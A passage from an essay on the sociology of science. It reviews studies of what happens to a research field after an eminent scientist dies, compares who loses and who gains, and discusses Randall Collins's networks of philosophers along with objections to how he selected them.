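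After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase among other researchers offset the decline within five years.

The additional papers were unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The number among the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. The additional papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere. Most of their authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so the growth did not come mainly from the dead scientist's established rivals.

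Newcomers seem to have stayed away without the eminent scientists using their power to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three others edited journals. Work by people outside the circle rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists and by only about 4% after the deaths of the others, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to challenge a famous person.

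A close circle of researchers could keep newcomers out even after its leader died. In the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, work by outsiders rose by 22% where the papers were relatively diverse, but by 7% where they were very similar. It rose by 14% where co-authorship was loose and by 7% where researchers mostly wrote with one another's co-authors. There was no sign of a rise where more of the dead scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues treat these results as suggestive, because many of the differences could be due to chance and tight circles may differ from loose ones in other ways. But the differences are all in the same direction, and they give some support to Diana Crane's worry about schools that control their own journals.

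Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined the unexpected deaths of 63 eminent life scientists and measured how similar each co-author's expertise had been to the dead scientist's. The quality of later work fell significantly only for co-authors who were intellectually close to the scientist. The quantity fell most for the closest and the most distant. Members of a research school are close to their teacher almost by definition, so on this evidence their work would suffer most from the teacher's death.

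### Who loses and who gains

The results disagree much less once one separates people by their relation to the person who was lost:

| Relation to the lost researcher | What happened afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | Worse careers | Waldinger on Germany |
| Department colleagues | No clear change | Waldinger on Germany; Borjas and Doran |
| Close collaborators | Less work, or less good work | Azoulay and colleagues; Si and Wang; Borjas and Doran, for the best collaborators |
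| Others working on the same subject | More papers | Borjas and Doran |
| Newcomers to the subject | More papers, many of them highly cited | Azoulay and colleagues |

Losing a leader can therefore harm the current students and still open the field to other people. Nobody has measured both effects in the same case, so it is hard to say which is larger. The newcomers in the life sciences did not publish more in total, so their papers in the field replaced work they would have done on other subjects. Azoulay and his co-authors decline to draw policy conclusions, and point out that a leader who controls a very young field may help it by keeping people to shared methods.

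They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. They suggest that newcomers may meet less resistance where people work alone. A mathematician or philosopher needs no laboratory and much less grant money, so control of grant panels should matter less. But mathematics has barriers that their study did not measure. For example, newcomers could need years to learn the language of Grothendieck's seminar, even if nobody opposed them.

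The fields also differ in size. A set of 76 similar papers is closer in scope to one of Moore's problems than to the whole of topology. Death also removes a researcher more completely than most other departures do. Severi ran his institute for life, and Grothendieck, after leaving his, could still accuse his former students of burying his work.

### Chains of philosophers

There is no comparable experiment for philosophy. The most ambitious substitute is *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), in which the sociologist Randall Collins mapped the links between teachers, pupils and rivals among more than 2,000 philosophers in Europe, the Islamic world, India, China and Japan. Such links connect Bertrand Russell to his pupil Wittgenstein, and Wittgenstein to his pupil Anscombe. Collins found that the most important philosophers usually had personal ties to other important ones and tended to appear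 in clusters, often as opponents.

Collins also proposed a "law of small numbers", under which only about three to six schools can hold philosophers' attention at once. There is seldom just one, because philosophers make their names by disagreeing, and a school without strong rivals tends to split. But an audience can follow only a few disputes, so when there are too many schools, some merge or fail to attract the next generation of students. If Collins is right, a school's decline makes room for another, much as the death of an eminent biologist makes room for newcomers. The replacement of Wittgenstein's followers by Quine's and Lewis's in American departments would be consistent with this, but also with several other explanations.

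The main objection is that Collins chose and ranked his philosophers by the space they receive in later histories of philosophy. Historians like to follow lines of influence, and a philosopher with famous pupils is more likely to be remembered because the pupils wrote about their teacher. A gifted philosopher who taught nobody, or whose pupils' books are lost, may not appear at all. The finding that great philosophers are well connected is therefore partly a result of how Collins selected them. The small number of schools may be too, since a chapter in a history has room for only a few.

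Collins defends his use of later histories by arguing that importance in philosophy consists of influence on later generations. This position is consistent, but it makes his chains poor evidence that teachers cause good philosophy rather than remembered philosophy. Bonino and Tripodi's study of American dissertations starts with a better sample, because it includes people who wrote on Wittgenstein and never got an academic post. A similar study of students whose supervisor died or left would come closer to Waldinger's test.
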